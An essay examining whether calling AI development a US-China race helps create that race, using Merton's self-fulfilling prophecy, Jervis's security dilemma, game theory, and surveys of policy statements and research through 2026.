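# Whether calling AI development a race makes it one

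## What the race claim says, and how a belief can make itself true

Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race, especially one between the United States and China. Critics argue that this description helps create the competition, because people who believe they are in a race hurry, and their hurry alarms their rivals. Others reply that the competition comes from the technology's value and would continue whatever people called it. The dispute matters for policy because a government that believes a rival is about to overtake it has a reason to delay safety rules and little reason to seek an agreement.

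On December 4, 2026, US President Donald Trump told reporters that the chip is the most powerful weapon in the world and that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026). He said the United States is ahead of China for now and gave much of the credit to the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump visited a chip factory in Arizona the same day, and Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) reports that he supports the industry partly because he wants to keep the Chinese behind in "a race for AI dominance". His remark about superintelligence is a pure example of the race frame, the description of AI development as a contest that the fastest side will win.

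### Four claims in one word

People who call AI development a race usually make four claims at once, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The claim that rivals are moving fast is the easiest to check. Race behaviour, meaning anything developers or states do to try to move faster than a rival, shows up in budgets, chip orders and release dates. Race incentives are a separate matter, and exist only where going fast really is each side's best selfish choice. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, by the researcher Katja Grace (2026), argues that people can race without these incentives. For example, prospectors might race to a valley with no gold in it, even though none of them would gain by getting there first.

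The finish line is also unclear. It is usually taken to be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test, and Washington has lately used "superintelligence" even more loosely. When the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to American computing in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) referred to hardware that data centres already use as "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". A politician who speaks of the superintelligence race may therefore mean AI in general, which has no obvious end point. The two countries may not have the same goal either. According to Brookings' *China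 is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

The remaining claim is that the winner's advantage lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The holder might, for instance, cripple an enemy's military command by cyberattack, or own a system that improves itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, doubted the idea in his annual letter for 2025, which Sam Roggeveen quotes at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang thought that Chinese labs trail American ones, but not by years. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, they would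 soon have superintelligence too, much as the United States failed to keep the atomic bomb to itself. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. The value of being first seems to depend on how hostile the rivals already are as well as on the technology.

A company can benefit from moving quickly even if there is no finish line or lasting prize. If it releases the better model in March, it may win customers it keeps until June, which is reason enough to hurry. But that doesn't make second place a catastrophe, and the case for taking very large risks to stay ahead usually depends on second place being catastrophic.

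### Merton's bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave a name to beliefs that bring about what they describe. He began with a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He illustrated the idea with an invented bank.

It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is sound, but a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though their pay day is Saturday. The queue makes the rumour more believable, so more depositors come to withdraw their money while they can. No ordinary bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals cause the bank to fail, and by Thursday night the rumour has become true.

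The bank run is itself a race, in which people who start racing give others a reason to race. On Tuesday a depositor gained nothing by hurrying. Once the queue had formed, the people at the back might get nothing, so hurrying was the best selfish choice even for a depositor who knew the rumour had started out false.

Merton's definition has three conditions: the belief is false at the start, it changes what people do, and what they do makes it true. He contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. For AI, the first condition has to include unsettled beliefs as well as false ones, since nobody can say for certain whether the United States and China would have raced if no one had told them they were racing. The second condition is not met if a government would have bought the same chips and written the same export rules without its speeches about racing.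 The third can be met by only some beliefs. Talk of a race may get rivals to hurry, and their hurry may make hurrying worthwhile, as it did in the bank run. But talk cannot make the first superintelligence a prize that its owner keeps for good, because that depends mostly on the technology and on how closely others follow.

Merton applied his idea to arms as well as banks. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, he writes, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Whoever predicted the war "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. For the same reason, seeing two countries race in 2026 cannot tell us whether earlier talk of a race helped to cause it.

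A better test is to see what happens when the belief changes and the rest of the situation stays roughly the same. Merton, whose main subject was racial prejudice, thought the history of trade unions provided such a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, could find work only at firms whose staff were on strike. Where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which should not have happened if the unionists had been right about them. Merton gives no figures for this, but the same test can be applied to other prophecies.

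In a footnote, he also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's conduct so that it fails to come true. Someone who warns of an AI race to get a treaty hopes the warning will prevent the race.

In Merton's view, people must give up the original belief to break the circle, and they seldom do so merely because someone has shown it to be unfounded. Deposit insurance helped make bank runs rare by removing the reason to panic, since insured depositors gain nothing by joining the queue, even if they half believe the rumour. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, since many of the weakest banks had already failed.

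### The security dilemma and two games

Rivals can also frighten each other without anyone starting from a false belief. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described how this happens in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority stands above states to make and enforce laws among them. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone, but many of the steps that make a state safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever the British intended, that navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at Britain, which Jervis thinks was half right. AI fits the pattern wherever the same model can find flaws in a country's own software for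 engineers to repair and in a rival's software for spies to use.

The security dilemma is worse for governments that do not know they are in it. A government convinced that everybody understands its arms as defensive will take an objection as a sign of guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1949 when he told the US Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis also describes the reverse mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and their policy "helped destroy Europe". A government that knows about the dilemma still has to work out which kind of rival it faces.

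Whether talk of a race can push two wary rivals into one depends on what each of them wants. Game theorists have two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. In a single round of this game, predicting a race doesn't change either side's best move, because racing is best whatever that side expects its rival to do.

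In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and racing if it expects racing. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one may still leave because he suspects that someone else is about to. Jervis argues that if a hunter voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to fear that he will leave, so they become likelier to leave themselves, which makes leaving the sensible choice for him. Critics of the race frame have a very similar process in mind.

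Real rivalries do not fit neatly into the two games. Jervis notes that if the same players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt. He also stresses how much a player can lose by being the only one to hold back. A starving hunter may go for the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in the same position, and reassurance will do little to restrain it. Americans debating a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous it would be to hold back alone. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that letting the Soviets build the bomb first made catastrophe almost certain.

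Planners can also fail to consider restraint. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would. An official who asks only who will win the AI race likewise overlooks the possibility that neither side races.

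### Companies and states

People also mix up two contests in the public argument. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and investment. States compete for power and security. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, and he answered by talking about the contest between states. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said that the United States leads China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

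Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to stay within the lead that American firms hold over China, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

The two contests need different remedies. Congress can bind every American lab with one law, so a lab that would like to slow down but fears its competitors can ask for a law that slows them too. The American and Chinese governments have no such authority above them and would have to rely on agreements that each can check. Either contest could also continue without the other. American labs would still compete for customers if China had no AI industry.

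The debate has three positions. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race helps to create one, because people act on it and their rivals respond. Defenders of the race frame hold that the race incentives are real and that the talk only describes them. Other critics think that the usual models of the race are wrong about the players and what they stand to gain, so companies and governments may be racing hard where speed does not serve them.

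## The case that race talk helps to create the race

The founding text for the view that race talk helps to create the race is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The five-page paper describes the risks of calling AI development a race, alongside the risks of actually racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, wrote it in November 2017, the same year that China's government announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI ethics.

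### Talking, racing and winning

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A senator who wrongly believes that China is about to overtake the United States may vote against a safety law, with the same effect as if the belief were true. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, applies Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction to research. It says that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely and discourages research groups from talking to each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that developers may cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict may become more likely.

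A separate worry is that someone could win the race. In a talk whose slides the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, has published, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed concerns about how a race to AGI would affect safety, fair use of the technology, cooperation and international tension, then asked separately, "What if race is won?" Even a careful and peaceful race could leave one company or government with far too much power. Race talk, the race itself and a victory also have different remedies. A president can stop using the word "race" at any time, but stopping a race takes agreements between rivals, and making victory safe takes some arrangement for sharing what the winner gains.

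The slides also suggest that race talk is most dangerous when people believe AGI is close. In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh saw many separate AI competitions with changing leaders, and AGI was speculative. He thought the dynamic might change if AGI came to seem imminent, because people might decide that there was no room for many winners and that nobody could catch the leader. "Beliefs matter", he added. This could happen even if AGI were not close, as long as the people who set budgets thought it was and that coming second would be a disaster.

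Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant in their abstract that race talk "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals. Their claim is best read as one about feedback, in which competition gives rise to race talk and the talk then adds to the competition. Pointing out that the labs were already competing in 2017 therefore doesn't count against their claim, which already includes that competition. But the concession also makes the claim hard to test, because in any later year some of the hurry will come from the talk and some from the competition that people were talking about.

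The paper also discusses what AI researchers could do about both dangers. It made sense to address researchers, because they have some bargaining power if labs are short of talent, and politicians and journalists rely on them to explain what the technology can do. Ó hÉigeartaigh put "Rhetoric" at the top of his 2019 list of things to work on immediately, ahead of cooperation and ways of sharing research. The 2018 paper briefly explores other descriptions of AI development that might encourage collaboration.

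### From a risk to a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh later makes a much stronger claim. In a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a paper on strategies for advanced AI, quotes him at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he says, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost entirely in the West. In his view, there is a race to AGI, but it is mostly among American companies. He adds that many prominent people who warn of a Chinese victory stand to gain from the warning, through their investments or looser rules.

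The fiction is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. It is the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance, which he writes "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that AI competition between the two countries was inevitable for now, but that Americans had mistaken it for a sprint to AGI, which China's leaders had not made a national target. Their argument is compatible with the two governments fighting over chips for years.

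"The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh writes. Calling the race a fiction brings the argument closer to Merton's original definition, in which the belief starts out false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on a paper he co-wrote, says that he considers the fiction dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

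American companies and officials have warned about an AI race with China since 2017. If China was still not racing to AGI in 2026, that is evidence that nine years of American talk have not yet made it race. Someone who thinks race talk helps to create the race can reply that the talk affected Americans first, by speeding up their companies and weakening their rules. Or they can say that the worst of the danger lies ahead, because Chinese leaders had little reason to chase AGI when they did not expect it soon.

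### Why China might feel compelled

Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a future race to superintelligence, because a rival might win it, it might set off a war, and whoever builds the system might lose control of it. They doubt that the United States and China are already in such a race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if the winner takes everything. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and it let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Even so, they write, China "may feel compelled" to race if the race narrative takes hold.

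Rendall and colleagues' account of the security dilemma suggests why race talk can help to create a race. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. A Chinese leader who thinks superintelligence is fantasy can ignore all this, but one who thinks it might be possible, and who hears an American president declare that whoever wins AI wins, has to consider what happens if the president is right. That leader is like Jervis's starving hunter, who can't risk being the only one left at his post.

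This is a prediction about how Chinese leaders will reason, and it has little support. For the sentence about China feeling compelled, Rendall and colleagues cite a magazine essay by Grace Werner. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argued that an us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI at home but gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. The prediction is sensible, but repeating it two years later adds no evidence. If the framing had a strong and rapid effect on Beijing, some of that effect should have been visible by October 2026.

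The prediction matters because the argument for racing depends on what other actors will do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025), written a year earlier by two of the same three researchers, found that racing serves a state's own interests only under several assumptions. One is that some other actor is racing or is likely to start. If China has no plan to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to race. But the assumption also covers future racing, so a country can make it true by acting on it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If Washington had launched one because it feared that China might race someday, it would have given China a much better reason to do so, and the planners could then have cited China's response as evidence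 that their assumption was correct.

### A lower bar for safety

Race talk could also do damage without any action by China. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such talk leads American officials to accept AI systems that would fail the tests they apply to other dangerous machines.

The argument rests on risk thresholds, which are levels of risk above which somebody must act. Engineers usually express them as numbers. On one common scale, a safety system at the strictest level may fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to invent this approach. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, and he wanted designers to aim far lower. Starr also thought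 that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr because he did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They say nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI, and AI companies instead make promises without figures, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Officials meanwhile treat caution as a way to lose the race. US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. A US Defense Department task force on how to evaluate large AI models for military use ended by setting up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

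The paper's subtitle calls weakened thresholds a self-fulfilling prophecy, in a slightly different sense from Ó hÉigeartaigh's. A military that fears falling behind China rushes to adopt AI systems that fail unpredictably and that China can attack, and this haste may itself put the military behind.

The comparison with the Cold War is weaker than it looks, because Starr's limits applied to civilian power stations, which were not part of a race with the Soviet Union, and the figures don't measure how carefully either side built its warheads. His example does show that a country can keep strict limits on one part of a technology while racing in another. Vance's remark shows that he links safety rules with losing, but not that he would want stricter rules if China had no AI industry.

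The same doubt applies to civilian rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, collects examples of American politicians using the race to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When Trump took office that year, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its safeguards "onerous" and a threat to American leadership in technology. The article argues that officials and companies use this rhetoric strategically. If so, they may have wanted fewer rules all along, and the talk changes policy only if it wins over undecided people. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, believes it does. She told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

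### The chain, step by step

In its full form, the argument that race talk creates a race between states has five steps:

1. Politicians and executives in one country say that they are in a race.
2. Their government spends more on AI and restricts what the rival can buy.
3. The rival's leaders take these moves as an attempt to hold their country down.
4. They respond with more spending, controls or secrecy of their own.
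5. People in the first country point to the response as proof that the race was real all along.

After step five, the race talk intensifies and the cycle repeats. Where to start the cycle is partly a choice. An American official, for example, might start with China's 2017 plan and treat the American talk as step three.

The best-supported part of this case is that race talk leads to bigger budgets and tighter export controls. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress should worry all Americans. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that the Defense Department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to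 advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of the officials behind those controls. Axios reporters later wrote that Biden's senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

So the people who talked about a race also wrote the policy. Yet officials have used the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Biden's officials thought winning meant keeping the best chips out of China. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Believing in a race therefore doesn't determine much by itself. It may lead officials in Washington to focus on how to beat China, while leaving the method to whoever holds office.

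There is less evidence about how the rival reads these moves. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. The story is plausible, and it suggests that race talk can strengthen the hawks inside a rival country without frightening its leaders, but it is one unnamed person's remark, reported secondhand. Chinese officials do complain in public about American fear-mongering, as the foreign ministry did in September 2026, but such complaints are easy to make and may not reflect what the officials think.

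Chinese officials could also conclude without any race talk that the United States wants to hold their country back. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says American efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. Officials in Beijing can learn this from the export rules. If the controls are what alarm them, race talk matters mostly because it helps produce the controls, and softening the speeches while keeping the controls would not reassure them.

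The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows where the chain is weakest. DeepSeek released a model called R1 on the day in January 2025 when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. David Sacks said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. This is almost exactly the fifth step as Merton described it, in which a believer cites events as proof. But R1 can hardly have been a reason for the decision, since it came out the same day.

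Nothing in the episode suggests that R1 was a response to American talk. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company wants to build AGI, but it could have wanted that for commercial or scientific reasons. According to Transformer, China's government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Its main AI plan doesn't mention AGI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, which might be an early response to the Americans or might just mean that Chinese planners are following AI news. People in Washington could cite R1 as proof of a race without knowing whether it was a response to American talk. The fifth step can therefore happen without the fourth, and the cycle can continue in one country because of events that the other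 country never meant as a response.

David Sacks opposed tight chip controls partly because he thought they would push China to make its own chips. This is some evidence that China would respond, and Sacks believes in the race, so he had no reason to help its critics. But he was talking about a reaction to controls, and a country that makes its own chips because it can no longer buy them may not want to reach AGI first.

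A shorter causal chain involves only the United States. American companies warn of Chinese AGI, politicians hold back rules that might slow the companies down, and the companies then race each other with fewer limits. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a similar process, in which American companies run the race and use the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it. This chain doesn't require Chinese officials to read or respond to anything, which are the weakest steps of the longer chain. But it still assumes that Congress or the states would have passed strong rules if nobody had mentioned China.

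### What the chain cannot show

A chain of plausible steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the four links between the five steps had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. Those numbers are only an illustration, and the steps can also have partial effects, with a little more talk producing slightly larger budgets. But readers tend to judge a story like this by its most vivid parts, such as Sacks's remark about R1, and to believe the rest because of them.

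Even a complete chain from race talk to racing would leave open whether the race would have happened anyway. Critics of race talk have made concessions that sharpen this question. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted in 2017 that strategies were already shifting. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* said in 2019 that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself", although its author wanted people to stop thinking in those terms. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises Washington's belief in a single decisive finish line but still calls the competition with China real. If competition came first and would have grown as the technology improved, the talk might have had little effect on it.

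In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against the race frame. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. But its accuracy matters a great deal, because if China would have raced anyway, a government that ignored the race to avoid provoking it would simply have started late.

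American chip policy comes closest here to meeting Merton's test, a change in belief without much change in anything else. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance, and they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers did not share this belief. One, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. Trump's administration later allowed the H200 sales. Beliefs in Washington had changed much more than China had, so what officials believe about AGI does seem to affect what they do.

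It is an untidy test, because the president, his advisers and his donors changed at the same time, and Nvidia badly wanted to sell the chips. The change also concerned beliefs about AGI, since both administrations kept saying they were in a race. It did not noticeably slow the companies. In 2025, with AGI sceptics advising the White House, frontier labs were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI. They wanted to win customers and beat each other, and would have wanted to even if nobody in Washington had ever mentioned China.

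## The case that the race is real and the talk only reports it

Defenders of the race frame can accept nearly every event the critics describe and still reject their explanation. Washington did talk about a race and restrict chip exports, but defenders argue that it did both because a hostile state was gaining on it in an important technology. On their account, a gentler name for the contest would have changed little besides the speeches. Their case draws on distrust between governments, the size of the prize and ordinary business competition, which don't always support the same conclusion.

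### Governments that cannot trust each other

A government that cannot be sure how a rival will use a new capability has to prepare for the worst use, whether or not anyone calls the situation a race. This is Jervis's security dilemma. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, add a political cause in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI is a means to the power to shape one. If they are right, the rivalry would continue even if people stopped calling it a race.

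Dodge and Hochberg complain that Washington talks about the rivalry too little. By their count, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, despite having "Winning the Race" in its title. The administration's 2026 defence strategy says that a "decent peace" with China is possible, but they answer that the administration "cannot decide for China" whether there will be such a peace. This is a difficulty for critics of the race frame, because American officials can change only what Americans say.

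Distrust would not require speed if the two sides could check an agreement, but Dodge and Hochberg think they could not. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector counting machines would see no difference. They conclude that going as fast as possible is the only plausible way to stay ahead. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes the point about inspection.)

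That step is weaker than the one about incompatible aims. Dodge and Hochberg also want America and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which is feasible because few suppliers make either. The small number of suppliers would also help inspectors estimate how much computing power each side has, though not what it does with it. Some chips are smuggled, as the paper acknowledges. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. But smuggling undermines export controls as much as it would undermine a treaty. Their example of Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty also has little to do with inspection, because the other powers knew about the breaches and lacked the will to act.

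The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, starts from a similar picture but reaches a different conclusion. He sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers, and he considers Beijing's fear rational. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Ferguson estimated that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China. He compares this lead to the period from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb. President Xi Jinping might decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting, and try to gain control of Taiwan, where nearly all the most sophisticated chips are made. Xi could reason this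 way even if he had never heard anyone call AI a race.

Ferguson does accept that talk has some effect. He thinks news reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the American war with Iran, and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. Critics of the race frame have been warning about exaggerated descriptions that frighten rivals.

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from China's lag. Dodge and Hochberg think China favours arms control because it wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, whereas China needs to discuss them now because its weakness exposes it to an American attack. He wants the United States and China to use their joint lead over everyone else to stop Mythos-level models from spreading. So someone can believe the race is real and still want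 to negotiate an end to it.

### What the winner would get

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument that the stakes make the race real in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

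Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead equals at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years behind would be as outmatched as Iraq was in the Gulf War. He thought even a lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive. This conclusion depends heavily on the rate. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would equal four years of ordinary progress, a much smaller gap than the one Iraq faced.

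He doubted that a shared fear of AI would produce a treaty, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by cheating. A secret programme to build superintelligence might gain everything, whereas a secret crash programme under the nuclear treaties of the 1980s would have gained little because each side still had thousands of warheads.

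Yet Aschenbrenner did not want a close race. He thought a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months to check that its systems were under control. Once it was clearly going to win, he thought, it could offer China a deal.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an otherwise hopeful essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei proposed something similar, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority while sharing the benefits with any country that joined, until the remaining holdouts were better off giving up the contest. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism seemed "too terrible to contemplate". The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally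 flawed and would harm America's security.

Amodei's company still holds this view. In May 2026 Anthropic called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. Dictators have always needed people to do their spying and policing, and powerful AI may remove that need. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that Beijing wants "run-the-table dominance" and has no interest in coexistence. Anthropic would profit from limits on its Chinese competitors, so its testimony calls for caution. But in September 2025 it also stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which loses it customers.

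American politicians now routinely make this argument. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a "decisive lead" (Washington Examiner, *The US-China AI war heats up*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that in September Trump suggested winning would itself help with AI's dangers and blamed warnings about them on unnamed "negative forces".

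Democrats use the frame too. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, who saw an "overwhelming consensus" that America must lead and attacked Trump for selling chips to China. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that Congress kept repeating the phrase without a strategy. Senator Bernie Sanders is an exception to the consensus. He wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he told the Senate in December he would "rather be safe than sorry".

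Much of this talk is looser than Aschenbrenner's argument. At the event where Mast spoke of superheroes, he and Senator Jim Banks described an "indefinite race", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). A race without a finish line may justify steady investment and export controls, but it gives little reason to gamble on an unsafe system. In testimony to the House, Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, distinguished the commercial race, which he said America could win, from the superintelligence race, which he said could only be "survived" and might call for a treaty.

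An article from the Lowy Institute takes the stakes argument to its extreme, describing a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology may destroy everyone but fear the other side's victory more. The article argues that because extinction would fall on everyone while only one side would win the prize, the rational move is to ignore the risk. That doesn't follow, because extinction would kill the winner too. A government can discount only the danger that would exist even if it stayed out, and that part is large only if the rival is really about to build the system.

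Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. This does not contradict Aschenbrenner, who wrote about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" and thought Washington should plan for that.

### Companies that would compete anyway

The evidence of a real race is better for companies. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google seemed far behind OpenAI. A year and a half later, Aschenbrenner noted that Google was competing seriously. Both companies are American, and Google's fear of losing business to OpenAI is enough to explain its hurry.

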